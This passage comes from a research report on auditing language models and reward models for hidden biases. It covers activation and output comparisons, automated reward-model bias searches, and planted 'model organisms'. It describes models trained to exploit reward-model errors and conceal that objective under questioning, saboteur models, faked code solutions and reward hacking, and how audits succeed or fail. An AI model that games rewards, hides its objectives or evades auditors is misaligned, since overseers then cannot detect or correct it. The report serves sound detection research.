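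These texts were not chosen to suit the fine-tuning topic, but the activation differences still pointed to it. The researchers used their method, the Activation Difference Lens, to interpret the differences in two ways. First, they translated the difference into the words it makes most probable. For a model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Second, they steered the fine-tuned model with a multiple of the difference while it wrote. When they asked the same model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, steering produced a "cozy cat coffee".

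Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 models with planted behaviours. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and only one, the model trained to love cats, had a preference of the kind discussed here. An agent built on GPT-5 received the words and the steered answers and could put five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models, and for 82% without any prompts. Agents without the words and steered answers did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

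The researchers suspected that the trace was a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can predict the texts better by leaning towards baking whatever the prompt. They tested this in three models by taking the part of the activations that lay along the difference and replacing it with the base model's values. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

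### The objection about narrow fine-tuning

This explanation casts doubt on the method's high success rate. A developer who accidentally trains a bias into a chat model is also training it on many other things, so leaning towards one topic all the time does not help the model. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace when they examined ordinary chat training.

Minder and colleagues also mixed ordinary text into the data used to train models on false facts. Adding one ordinary text for every ten about the false facts made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the core topic. The smallest Llama model also learned the false facts less well, but this loss was much smaller in the other models, so a planted belief can remain after most of its trace has gone. The researchers conclude that narrowly trained models may be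 poor stand-ins for models that acquire a behaviour during normal training.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' output scores instead of their activations. At each of the first 30 token positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised the most, then ranks all tokens by how often they appear on these lists. This method found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every tested ratio of ordinary texts to texts about the false facts in the fine-tuning data, up to two to one.

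Kocher and colleagues also applied it to a 70-billion-parameter model with 52 planted biases, and the top words related to at least a third of them. The words included "chocolate", from a bias towards recipes that contain it, and "Kotlin", a programming language, though an auditor would still have had to discover which feature of Kotlin code the bias concerned. Colour words, which related to a bias in Spanish answers, came up when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual texts, so the choice of text can determine which biases an auditor sees.

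A negative opinion is harder to spot than a favourite ingredient. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a small model to take a negative view of Elon Musk and chose 12 words typical of its criticism, such as "reckless". The highest-ranked of these words came 116th with Diff Mining and 2,209th with the Activation Difference Lens. A method that directly compares the two models' weights ranked one of the words 20th. Comparing activations or probabilities works only if the behaviour leaves a trace in ordinary text, and the researchers found that it does not always leave one.

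Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. In one test, the hidden behaviour switched off refusals. Words about refusing ranked as high for the control as for the model with the behaviour, so the method had detected the subject of the training rather than the hidden behaviour. A similar control for Distill to Detect would be a model trained on the same kind of number sequences, generated by a teacher with no favourite animal.

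### Biases without a vocabulary

A list or an amplified answer can reveal words associated with owls, cats or chocolate, but no particular words correspond to the shift in the trust ratings. Training made an 8 slightly more probable when the person described was older, and there is no reason to expect a recognizable preference about age to appear on random web text. A cartridge might amplify this shift, but an auditor would still have to compare ratings of older and younger people to see it.

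Talaei and colleagues leave demographic stereotypes and political framing to future work, because such biases may not be concentrated in a few patterns. They also accept that their method will miss very weak biases, but argue that these are unlikely to alter behaviour. This argument is less convincing for a model that decides on many thousands of loans, because the effects of even a small shift add up.

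### Who has the earlier version

Outsiders can rarely use these methods on commercial models because they usually don't have the earlier version. Diff Mining needs the output scores of both models, and the Activation Difference Lens needs the activations of both. Distill to Detect needs the suspect model's probabilities and a copy of the base model to attach the cartridge to. Developers have all of this for their own models. So does a company that pays a contractor to fine-tune an open model, the situation Talaei and colleagues consider.

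A model can also be compared with a version older than the most recent one, which brings more of its training into the comparison. Minder and colleagues compared some of their fine-tuned chat models with the original pretrained models, so that the differences included all of the chat training, and their agent identified the false facts about as well as before. But anything the two versions share cancels out, so a preference acquired in pre-training will not appear in the difference, even if it affects every answer.

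## Searching for biases nobody has named

Most of the methods so far test for a bias that someone already suspects. Counterfactual pairs can measure how much a stranger's age affects a trust rating, but someone has to think of age first. Much research on reward models also starts with features already suspected of causing bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for instance, studied five features of style, including length and the number of paragraphs, that earlier research or its own experiments had already shown to affect models. To find a new bias, an auditor also needs a way to come up with possible biases to test.

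### Why random prompts are not enough

An auditor who has no particular bias in mind could try giving the model a large number of random prompts. For a topic that makes up one prompt in 10,000, the 30,000 prompts calculated earlier give a 95% chance of getting at least one answer on that topic, but one answer is rarely enough to reveal a bias. Suppose a model always recommends the same one of five equally good brands of hiking boots, while an unbiased model would choose at random. A single recommendation looks the same in both cases. Three matching recommendations would be some evidence of bias, because an unbiased model would give them only 4% of the time.

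Three matching answers might satisfy an auditor who suspected hiking boots from the start, but an auditor who checked 10,000 similar topics would see three matching answers on about 400 of them by chance. Nine matching answers would be much more convincing, since chance would produce them on only 0.03 topics out of 10,000 on average.

| Answers wanted on the topic | Random prompts for a 95% chance | Prompts if the auditor names the topic |
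|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 63,000 | 3 |
| 9 | 144,000 | 9 |

Asking nine questions about each of 1,000 suspected topics would take 9,000 prompts, a sixteenth as many as the random search. But it would find nothing if hiking boots were not on the list.

### A search that makes its own list

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models write and improve the list. They searched for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that was then at the top of the benchmark RewardBench 2. For each feature that an answer might have, they measured two things:

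reward effect = average of (reward with the feature − reward without it)

judge's preference = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the answer with the feature

The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a tie counted as half. A feature qualified as a bias if it raised the reward but the judge's preference for it was below 50%.

They ran the search separately on 20 topics, because a reward model's preferences can depend on the subject. Skywork's reward for lists, for example, was 0.02 points on a broad mixture of prompts and 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides. For each topic, the search went through these steps:

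1. *Proposing.* Six open models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers. A language model compares answers to the same prompt and lists features that go with the scores. The researchers reverse the scores it sees, so that features the reward model likes look like faults. They also don't mention reward-model biases, because it might then repeat ones it has read about.
2. *Rewriting.* GPT-5-mini adds each feature to existing answers and changes as little else as possible.
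3. *Scoring.* The reward model and the judge compare the edited answers with the originals, and the program drops the least promising features.
4. *Mutating.* A language model writes four variations of each surviving feature, and the program returns to step 2. It does this for five rounds.

The researchers then checked the finalists on new prompts, using three rewriters from different companies, and removed duplicates and features that seemed harmless. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. In a final test on prompts not used in the search, 10 of the 17 had statistically significant effects on both the reward model and the judge. The table shows some of the results, with the range across the three rewriters.

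| Feature | Topic | Reward effect | Judge's preference | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.0 to +1.3 | 2% | Yes |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official | Made-up events | +1.1 to +1.3 | 8% to 18% | Yes |
| Claim to learn continuously | The model's own consciousness | +0.6 to +1.0 | 11% to 12% | Yes |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.5 to +3.2 | 17% to 26% | Yes |
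| Ending with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | +0.9 to +1.0 | 50% | No |
| Long paragraphs instead of short lines | Ideas for TikTok | +0.3 to +6.4 | 18% to 33% | No |

The evidence is weaker for two of the ten confirmed biases: encouraging people who believe a conspiracy theory to document their observations, and describing the mistakes that get people caught doing something unethical. In both cases, the reward model clearly favoured the edits by GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, while the judge clearly disfavoured those by GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. Only GPT-5-mini's edits therefore show the disagreement that defines a bias.

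Some edits also changed more than the intended feature. In one published pair, a five-word refusal to help someone sneak into a concert grew to 29 words when the rewriter mentioned common mistakes that get people caught. The reward model may simply have preferred a longer reply to a bare refusal. A control that added a neutral sentence of the same length would show whether the content mattered.

The definition also excludes some of the biases this report covers. The reward model favoured "Hope this helps!" with all three rewriters. A polite closing should not affect the score of a debugging answer, so this preference is a learned bias in the sense used here, but it failed the test because the judge showed no preference for or against the phrase.

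### The triple spaces

The preference for triple spaces surprised the researchers most. It was discovered after a typing error in one of the sampled answers led the search to include typography.

| Round | Feature | Reward effect | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
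| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two features lowered the reward model's score, so a search that kept only features that raised it would have dropped them. This search dropped at most 40% of the candidates in each round for low reward, which gave it time to reach a variation that raised the score.

When the researchers tested triple spaces on all 20 topics, the effect ranged from +2.4 points for conspiracy theories to −3.7 for workplace emails. The effects averaged only about +0.07, so a search over a mix of topics would probably have found nothing.

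These figures also give a rough idea of how much the search misses. It found the preference only on political opinions, although the preference was clearly positive on 11 topics and much stronger on two of them than on political opinions. A preference this widespread came to light through one typing error, which casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' argument that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive biases.

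A language model trained on Skywork's scores might never learn to use triple spaces, because reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already writes sometimes, and none of the sampled answers contained them. The model is more likely to learn to tell people who believe a conspiracy theory that their vigilance shows responsible scepticism. The effect on reward was at most about 1 point, but 33% of the sampled answers already included this.

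### Invented details and the value of iteration

On questions about events that never happened, the search found that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with unsourced quotations. In one pair, the rewriter had added a quotation, "That's false," from an editor-in-chief called Jane Doe. This led the researchers to write and test a broader description, which asked for specific and subtly false details about the event. These details raised the reward by an average of 2.52 points, about twice as much as the quotations. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that increase corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred, but the judge preferred answers with the details only 15.6% of the time. The search had found a special case of a larger bias, but the researchers had to identify the general one themselves.

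The researchers also tested whether the repeated rounds helped. They compared three searches that each tried 320 features: five rounds with four variations per feature, three rounds with eight, and a single round with no further improvement. To avoid counting near-duplicates as separate discoveries, they used the score

score = sum over biases of reward effect × (1 − similarity to the most similar stronger bias)

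The five-round search did best and the single-round search did worst. But the researchers ran each search only once, and only six topics produced any biases, so they say firm conclusions would need more runs. The way the search developed the triple-spaces hypothesis from earlier ones is a better argument for iteration, because none of the sampled answers contained triple spaces for a single round to notice.

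### Searches that start from data

A search can also begin with a model's training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looked for shortcuts in text classifiers, which are models that sort texts into categories. GPT-4o read training examples without their labels and proposed surface patterns, each with a line of code to check whether a text contained it. *UNMASK* used this code, rather than a language model's judgment, to count how often each pattern occurred with each label. It kept patterns whose association with a label reappeared in data it had set aside.

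In the main experiment, the classifiers decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The program reduced 625 proposals to ten patterns, including negation words in the second sentence, which often appeared in examples labelled "contradiction". An association in the data doesn't show that a trained model relies on it, so GPT-4o edited each pattern out of real examples without changing the correct label. Removing the negation words lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 percentage points. This check confirmed nine of the ten patterns in BERT and six in RoBERTa, a related model with more thorough pre-training.

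The pattern most strongly associated with a label failed the check in both models, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the models don't use it. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because the test had only 27 usable edits, which gave it a power of 34%, and the average drop of 7.4 points was larger than for two of the patterns confirmed in BERT.

In online comments labelled for toxicity, six of the ten patterns the method found contained words for demographic groups. Together they covered all the groups that the dataset's annotators had marked except "male" and "female", six of eight, although the method had no access to those annotations. Removing religious words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points, but many edits removed several patterns at once, so this is an upper limit for religion alone. A simpler search for the single words most associated with toxicity found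 only insults.

Ravuru and Srivastava then applied the first half of the method to the preference data in RewardBench 2. Apologies were common in preferred answers to safety questions, and in one subset, answers of more than 300 words were usually rejected. They had no reward model to test, so these findings describe only the data. Many reward models favour long answers, the opposite of what they would learn from this length pattern.

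*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started instead from pairs of answers that a reward model had ranked. It trained small language models to read a pair and propose which feature of the winning answer earned it the higher reward. Each explanation then had to pass two tests: adding the feature to the losing answer should raise its reward, and removing it from the winning answer should lower it. Further training made the small models more likely to produce explanations that passed both tests.

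On 300 new pairs for each reward model, between 38% and 48% of the explanations passed both tests, depending on the models involved. The rate was 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training, and 19% to 23% for a method with a fixed list of features. The tests are lenient because they count any change in the right direction, however small. If edits moved the reward up or down at random, 25% of explanations would pass.

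To find biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. They kept explanations that passed both tests and came from pairs where the model had disagreed with the human choice. GPT-5.5 grouped these into six habits that the model rewarded:

- padding the answer with redundant explanation
- polished or technical language
- repeating the user's own details
- bringing in neighbouring topics
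- firmer wording
- precise statements of uncertainty, such as "roughly 80–90% confidence"

They then retrained the reward model on pairs in which the rejected answer had one of these features, mixed with ordinary preference data. The model's score on a benchmark of reward hacks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary data alone raised it to 76.2%, so the discovered features account for only 2.5 of the 8.5 points. For a newer Skywork model, the features added 0.4 points.

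### The searcher's vocabulary

Each of these searches relies on a language model to put the bias into words, so it misses any bias that the model can't express or doesn't propose. In *UNMASK*, the bias must also fit into a line of code, which rules out most differences of topic and style. In one subset of the preference data, none of the 95 proposed patterns passed the statistical test. Ravuru and Srivastava could not tell whether the data had no shortcuts or had shortcuts that their code couldn't describe.

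He and colleagues describe their explanations as open-ended, but the prompt for the first training examples listed length, redundancy, formatting, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts. At least three of the six discovered habits closely match items on that list. About a fifth of the training pairs also came from datasets built around known reward hacks, including one by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

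Wang and colleagues avoided suggesting any biases to their searcher, but its proposals still depended partly on its prior expectations. In a separate test, they raised the rewards of answers with a chosen feature, such as an opening like "Sure" or "Certainly". The searcher could name the right feature even when random noise almost hid the added reward, so it was not relying only on the scores. It did best when the feature was neither rare nor nearly universal in the answers. An unusual feature is therefore hard for the searcher to propose, and harder still if few of the sampled answers have it.

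Some biases may have no useful description. For example, Fein and colleagues found a bias about one language model's style, and a searcher that only read the answers would have had little to name in it.

When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from the same company, it proposed nine of the ten patterns GPT-4o had proposed. This shows that the method doesn't depend on one model. But using a second searcher is of limited help, because two models that learned from similar text can also overlook the same patterns.

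### When the auditor shares the bias

A search can also miss a bias that it has already proposed. Wang and colleagues report a feature only if the judge disfavors it, so if their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had also favored invented quotations, as Skywork did, the search would have treated them as a sign of quality and discarded them.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of judge matters. One reward model in the study had learned to favour answers containing the word "AI". In 1,000 pairs of similar answers, it gave the higher reward to the one with "AI" 76.9% of the time. A model the researchers trained by direct preference optimisation showed the same preference in 74.4% of pairs. Either model would have rewarded the bias if used to judge the other. Four outside reward models gave lower average rewards to the answers with "AI", so any of them could have exposed the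 bias.

A rewriter can also change more than the feature under test. Wang and colleagues usually compared an edited answer with the untouched original, so any extra changes appeared in only one of the two. If the reward model scores those changes higher, the search can attribute the higher reward to the wrong feature. This can't explain every result, since adding emojis lowered the reward by an average of 2.2 points. Rewriting both answers, one with the feature and one without, would cancel out most of the changes they share. But if the rewriter always adds the feature under test, both versions will contain it and the comparison will miss the bias.

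Using varied models reduces these risks to the extent that the models' biases are independent. Three judges that each have a 30% chance of sharing a bias will all share it 2.7% of the time if those chances are independent, but up to 30% of the time if they learned it from the same source. The three rewriters came from different companies, but all were recent commercial language models.

People can supply a reference that doesn't depend on another model's preferences. He and colleagues used human choices, which would expose a preference that only AI systems share, but not one that people also have, such as the preference for lists that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in both people and reward models. People can also suggest features, as with the invented details, though their suggestions have limits too.

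An auditor doesn't need a judge's preference when an attribute plainly should not matter. If two loan applications differ only in the applicant's religion, their approval rates should be the same, whatever any model prefers. Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline for loans works this way. A model that shares the audited model's preference may still fail to propose the attribute or may write poor edits, but its preference can't cause a measured shift to be mistaken for better quality.

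Auditors could search the reward model's activations for biases without first proposing any. They can rank the features of a sparse autoencoder by their effect on the reward before anyone has named them. Interpreting the results still requires describing the features in words. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), GPT-4o wrote the descriptions after reading texts that activated each feature. If a description misses what a feature represents, auditors still have the feature to investigate, whereas a search limited to biases someone has put into words would not give them that lead.

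Nobody has yet shown that this approach finds unknown biases reliably. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) thought their version was unlikely to find spurious features in a large dataset without supervision, because it had missed some of the features that affected the reward. Wang and colleagues also looked for undesirable features that raised Skywork's scores. Their first attempts were less successful than the search in words, but they still consider the approach viable.

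## Testing the methods on models with planted preferences

Nobody has a complete list of a commercial model's biases, so researchers cannot tell which ones a search has missed. They therefore also test their methods on planted-preference models, which they train to have a known hidden preference. They usually call these "model organisms", after the species that biologists study in the laboratory. The models that preferred owls or Fanta were examples.

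### Why a detection rate needs known answers

When researchers know what they planted, they can calculate two rates:

detection rate = planted behaviours the method identifies / planted behaviours tested

false-alarm rate = clean models in which the method reports a bias / clean models tested

The false alarm rate matters most when biases are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a bias, and a method detects 60% of these but also flags 20% of the clean models. It will report 6 real biases and 18 false ones, so three quarters of its reports will be wrong.

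Few tests include clean models, but *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the clean ones. This is encouraging, but a method with a false-alarm rate as high as 78% would still have a 5% chance of passing two clean models. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 10% would take 29 clean models without a false alarm. The saboteurs also had no training in concealment.

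### The auditing game

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, such as a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams of human auditors who did not know about this training investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This shows that auditors can succeed against concealment, but four teams are too few to estimate precisely how often. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

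Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B in three stages:

1. They trained it on invented documents, such as news about a fictional Oxford study, that described 52 errors in reward models.
2. They used direct preference optimisation to favour answers that exploited many of the errors over answers that exploited few. They left five of the errors out of this stage, but the model learned to exploit those too, which suggests that it had acquired a general tendency.
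3. They had Claude question the model about its objective, then trained it to prefer answers that concealed the objective over answers that revealed it.

After the third stage, the model almost never revealed the objective under questioning, even when the questioner already knew about the errors. Two less direct techniques also failed: having the model write the user's next message, and having it continue a third-person text about "the assistant". Marks and colleagues had found relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples with these techniques, respectively, while the replication found almost none in 100 samples of each. The difference from 11.4% is clear, but the difference from 1.2% could be due to chance, because at that rate 100 samples would contain no relevant information about 30% of the time.

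The replication did find a trace inside the model. One feature of a sparse autoencoder became active when the model exploited an error, for example by adding a country's population in brackets or recommending a film. In ordinary Llama, the same feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry and machine learning. The researchers did not run a new game, so they don't know whether this clue would have helped an auditor. Kocher and colleagues compared the word probabilities of a model that has these 52 biases with those of its earlier version. They found "AI" among the top words, which points to the theme the biases share.

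Most of the model's habits were easy to see. For example, it told one user that "July has 31.0 days". The teams had to work out why the model behaved so oddly, whereas an auditor looking for a small shift in loan decisions has no odd behavior to start from.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Testing an auditing technique on a single model cannot show whether it works in general, so *AuditBench* has 56 models, covering 14 behaviours with four versions of each. Some of the models flatter the user or become more peppy as a conversation goes on. Others show their behaviour only on certain topics, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or expressing scepticism about specific AI regulations.

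Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. According to their summary of the project, when asked about themselves, models trained on conversations disclosed the behaviour about 9% of the time, and models trained on documents about 51% of the time. The researchers then trained every model not to disclose its behaviour, using two methods. One of these, KTO, also penalised answers that gave the behaviour away, and it produced models that were harder to audit.

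The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model, usually had one extra tool, and ended each run by submitting ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, one of which was chat alone.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
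| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |

Prefilling makes the model continue an answer whose first words the auditor has written. User sampling has the model write the user's message, and text completion has it continue plain text outside any conversation. These techniques helped only when a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts, it did no better than with chat alone.

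Text completion's 58.0% success rate is an average over very different results. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, which implies only about 31% on those trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour has learned a written description of that behaviour, and text completion can get the model to reproduce it. A bias that comes from a faulty reward model has no such description, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how often text completion would detect one.

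Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the same concealment training, and lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training. The best of them included activation oracles, models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

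The averages also depend on which behaviours the researchers chose. With Petri's transcripts, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but it identified concern for animals in only 37 runs, down from 60. If such differences had a standard deviation of 20 points across behaviours, the average over 14 behaviours would have a standard error of about 5 points, so Petri's overall disadvantage of 4.6 points could disappear with another set of behaviours.

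### Why good evidence may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool's output without the agent and found that tools with informative output did not always improve the audit. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the runs that offered ordinary text completion, the agent never tried the tool. When it used prefilling, it often made the model begin with words that the model would probably have written anyway.

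A tool can also distract the agent from a better approach. Petri turns short scenario descriptions into long conversations, and most of its standard scenarios concern sabotage. Agents that read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviours. Honesty steering, which adds a vector meant to make the model more honest, often led models to report faults they did not have.

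An agent can have relevant evidence and still miss the right hypothesis. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems, and a sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tested whether the model was faking its solutions.

A diffuse bias would make all of these problems worse. *AuditBench* kept only 50 of about 318 Petri conversations per model, the ones a judge had rated most concerning and bizarre. A trust rating of 8 instead of 7 is neither concerning nor bizarre, so this filter would remove the evidence before the agent saw it. None of the 12 extra tools runs counterfactual pairs. The agent could write a few pairs by hand, but far too few to detect a 3-point bias, even if it already suspected the attribute.

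### Training a model to describe itself

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have a known behaviour. They then trained a single LoRA add-on, the introspection adapter, to make any of these copies describe its learned behaviour when asked. A second round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

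The adapter was not trained on the *AuditBench* models, but it elicited at least one correct description from 50 of the 56. An investigator agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. This lead may be smaller, because *AuditBench* now reports 58.0% for text completion after its researchers corrected a fault in some of the models and reran the experiments.

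The grading was also generous. If a model tended to write overlong answers, a statement that it had "issues with response length" counted as correct. A description that doesn't give the direction of a bias would be of limited use to an auditor of loan decisions, who needs to know which group a model favours. By contrast, Talaei and colleagues counted a vague answer such as "the model seems to like animals" as a failure when the planted preference was for owls.

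The replicated auditing-game model disclosed 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and two without it. Even with the adapter, the model never stated the underlying objective of exploiting reward models.

It is uncertain whether a model could report a preference that it does not represent in words. There is some reason for optimism, because 98 of the training models had learned a decision rule, such as always buying the cheapest home, from examples that Shenoy and colleagues had rewritten to remove any mention of the rule. But these rules settled every decision, and each began as a written instruction to the model that produced the examples, neither of which is true of a 3-point preference acquired from a faulty scorer.

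Another experiment suggests that an adapter might reveal only part of such a preference. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter often revealed this compliance, but not that a cipher was involved. The researchers attribute this to the cipher's name appearing only in the users' messages, which the models had not learned to write. An applicant's age also appears only in the user's message, so an adapter might reveal that a model gives high ratings, but not to whom.

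The adapter also produced false alarms. When applied to the original Llama, it often reported behaviours that it had learned about in training but that Llama did not have. A version trained on yes-or-no questions was over 90% accurate at detecting whether a model had a named behaviour. This version could be a quick first check, but using it to check for many attributes would still produce false alarms.

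Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use further training to test a specific suspicion. They train the suspect model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but update only a small share of the adjustable weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should need fewer of them to show it openly. The researchers measure

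recovered elicitability = behaviour score with limited training / behaviour score with full training

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. When Kane and colleagues updated 5% of the model's weights, the figure for this behaviour was 0.64. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had found in the model. The auditor doesn't need to know which prompts trigger the behaviour, but does need to suspect the behaviour itself. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

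### Planting a bias in decisions

In two other sets of models, the planted behaviour is a choice rather than a writing style, which makes it closer to the biases that leave no visible trace.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car from ten listed details, of which only one to four mattered. Some models also learned to state the true reason for each decision, others learned to give a false reason about irrelevant details, and a third group learned only the answers. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the model's other decisions.

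When the model's stated reasons were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool that examined the model's internals. When they were false or missing, the most useful tools were based on gradients, which estimate how much the model's leaning towards yes would change if its internal representation of each detail changed slightly. These tools improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

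Gradients are attractive for finding unknown biases because they rank every detail in the prompt, so the auditor doesn't have to suspect a particular one first. But in *Pando*, every detail either belonged to the rule or was irrelevant. If an applicant's religion moved the approval rate by 3 points, it would probably rank far below income and debts and be hard to tell from noise.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted three medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B. The models learned to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, or to give Asian patients low doses. The training data also included versions of the cases without the relevant attribute, and the models learned to give the original answer to those. The researchers trained the models only on the final answer, so any reasoning a model wrote came from Llama's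 original training.

An auditing agent then investigated 163 of these models. It found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Its success with prompting alone correlated closely (0.79) with how often a model's reasoning openly used the bias, so the agent did best where the bias left a visible trace. Each audit also began with ten cases in which the model had shown the bias, which helped the agent considerably. The biases were large too, and one of the age-bias models chose the planted answer in about 72% of the relevant cases.

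### Do the planted models resemble real ones?

The *AuditBench* agent reliably found behaviours such as flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion by chatting. These behaviours show in ordinary answers, so finding them is weak evidence that the agent could find a preference that changes a few loan decisions in a hundred.

Some of the subtler behaviours may be too weak to serve as a test. If a model hardly differs from the original, an auditor who reports nothing unusual may be right. Before using smaller *AuditBench* models based on Qwen3 14B, Kane and colleagues checked whether each one showed its behaviour in more than half of the answers where it should. They also required it to show the behaviour more often than ordinary Qwen, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 points. Only 7 of 13 models passed. Those that failed included the model with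 a secret loyalty to Russia and the one that tends to promote itself, whose behaviours are two of the closest to a learned bias.

Such a strict check also has a drawback, because it would have rejected every natural bias that Arcuschin and colleagues found. Those biases moved decisions by at most 6 points. The team, too, planted much stronger biases than these. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring a planted bias precisely instead of requiring it to be large.

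Planting a behaviour can also change a model in ways that make an audit easier or harder. In 20.3% of sampled audit transcripts from an early version of *AuditBench*, the model went on to write the user's next message after its own answer. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to faulty training data, corrected the data and retrained the affected models. Narrow fine-tuning also leaves traces in a model's activations that can make an audit unrealistically easy.

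Wang, Bau and Wallace found that such side effects are related to how well the auditing tools appear to work. They retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with direct preference optimisation, using the same hidden rules. The original models kept only 85.7% of the base model's score for chat quality, and a judge could easily tell their reasoning from the base model's. The retrained models were much closer to the base model on both measures. The logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, tended to become more useful where retraining restored more of a model's general ability. A tool can therefore fail on a planted model partly because the training damaged the model.

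Mixing ordinary chat data into the training is a common remedy that can weaken the traces in the activations. In the medical models, however, it made the reasoning easier to tell apart from the base model's, for instance because the reasoning contained more bulleted lists.

### A benchmark for small shifts

A test of whether auditors can find diffuse biases would need models with small shifts of known size, for example 1, 3 and 10 percentage points, and clean models for comparison. Existing techniques are sufficient to build one:

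1. *Planting.* Choose an attribute at random from a long list and train a model to favour it strongly in loan decisions. Use only the decisions as training data, so that no text describes the bias.
2. *Shrinking.* Mix the result with the base model until the bias has the intended size.
3. *Measuring.* Check the size on new counterfactual pairs and subtract any effect the base model already had.
4. *Controls.* Train clean models in the same way on the same applications, but with the favoured decisions balanced across the attribute.

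For the second step, Wang, Bau and Wallace provide a suitable method, which they use to make planted models more realistic:

new weights = (1 − q) × base model's weights + q × biased model's weights

The bias has its full strength at q = 1 and is gone at q = 0, but its effect does not shrink in proportion to q. In the age-bias model, the effect was unchanged at q = 0.8 and fell below the researchers' threshold only at q = 0.6 or less, so it has to be measured separately at each setting. If 10% of pairs are discordant, measuring a 1-point effect to within half a point takes about 15,400 pairs.

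The table shows how many pairs an auditor would need for 80% power, first if they already suspected the attribute and then if they had to test 100 attributes with a Bonferroni correction. These numbers apply if 10% of pairs are discordant, or 12% for the largest effect.

| Planted effect | Pairs, attribute suspected | Pairs, 100 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 90 | 22,000 |
| 3 points | 870 | 207,000 |
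| 1 point | 7,850 | 1,870,000 |

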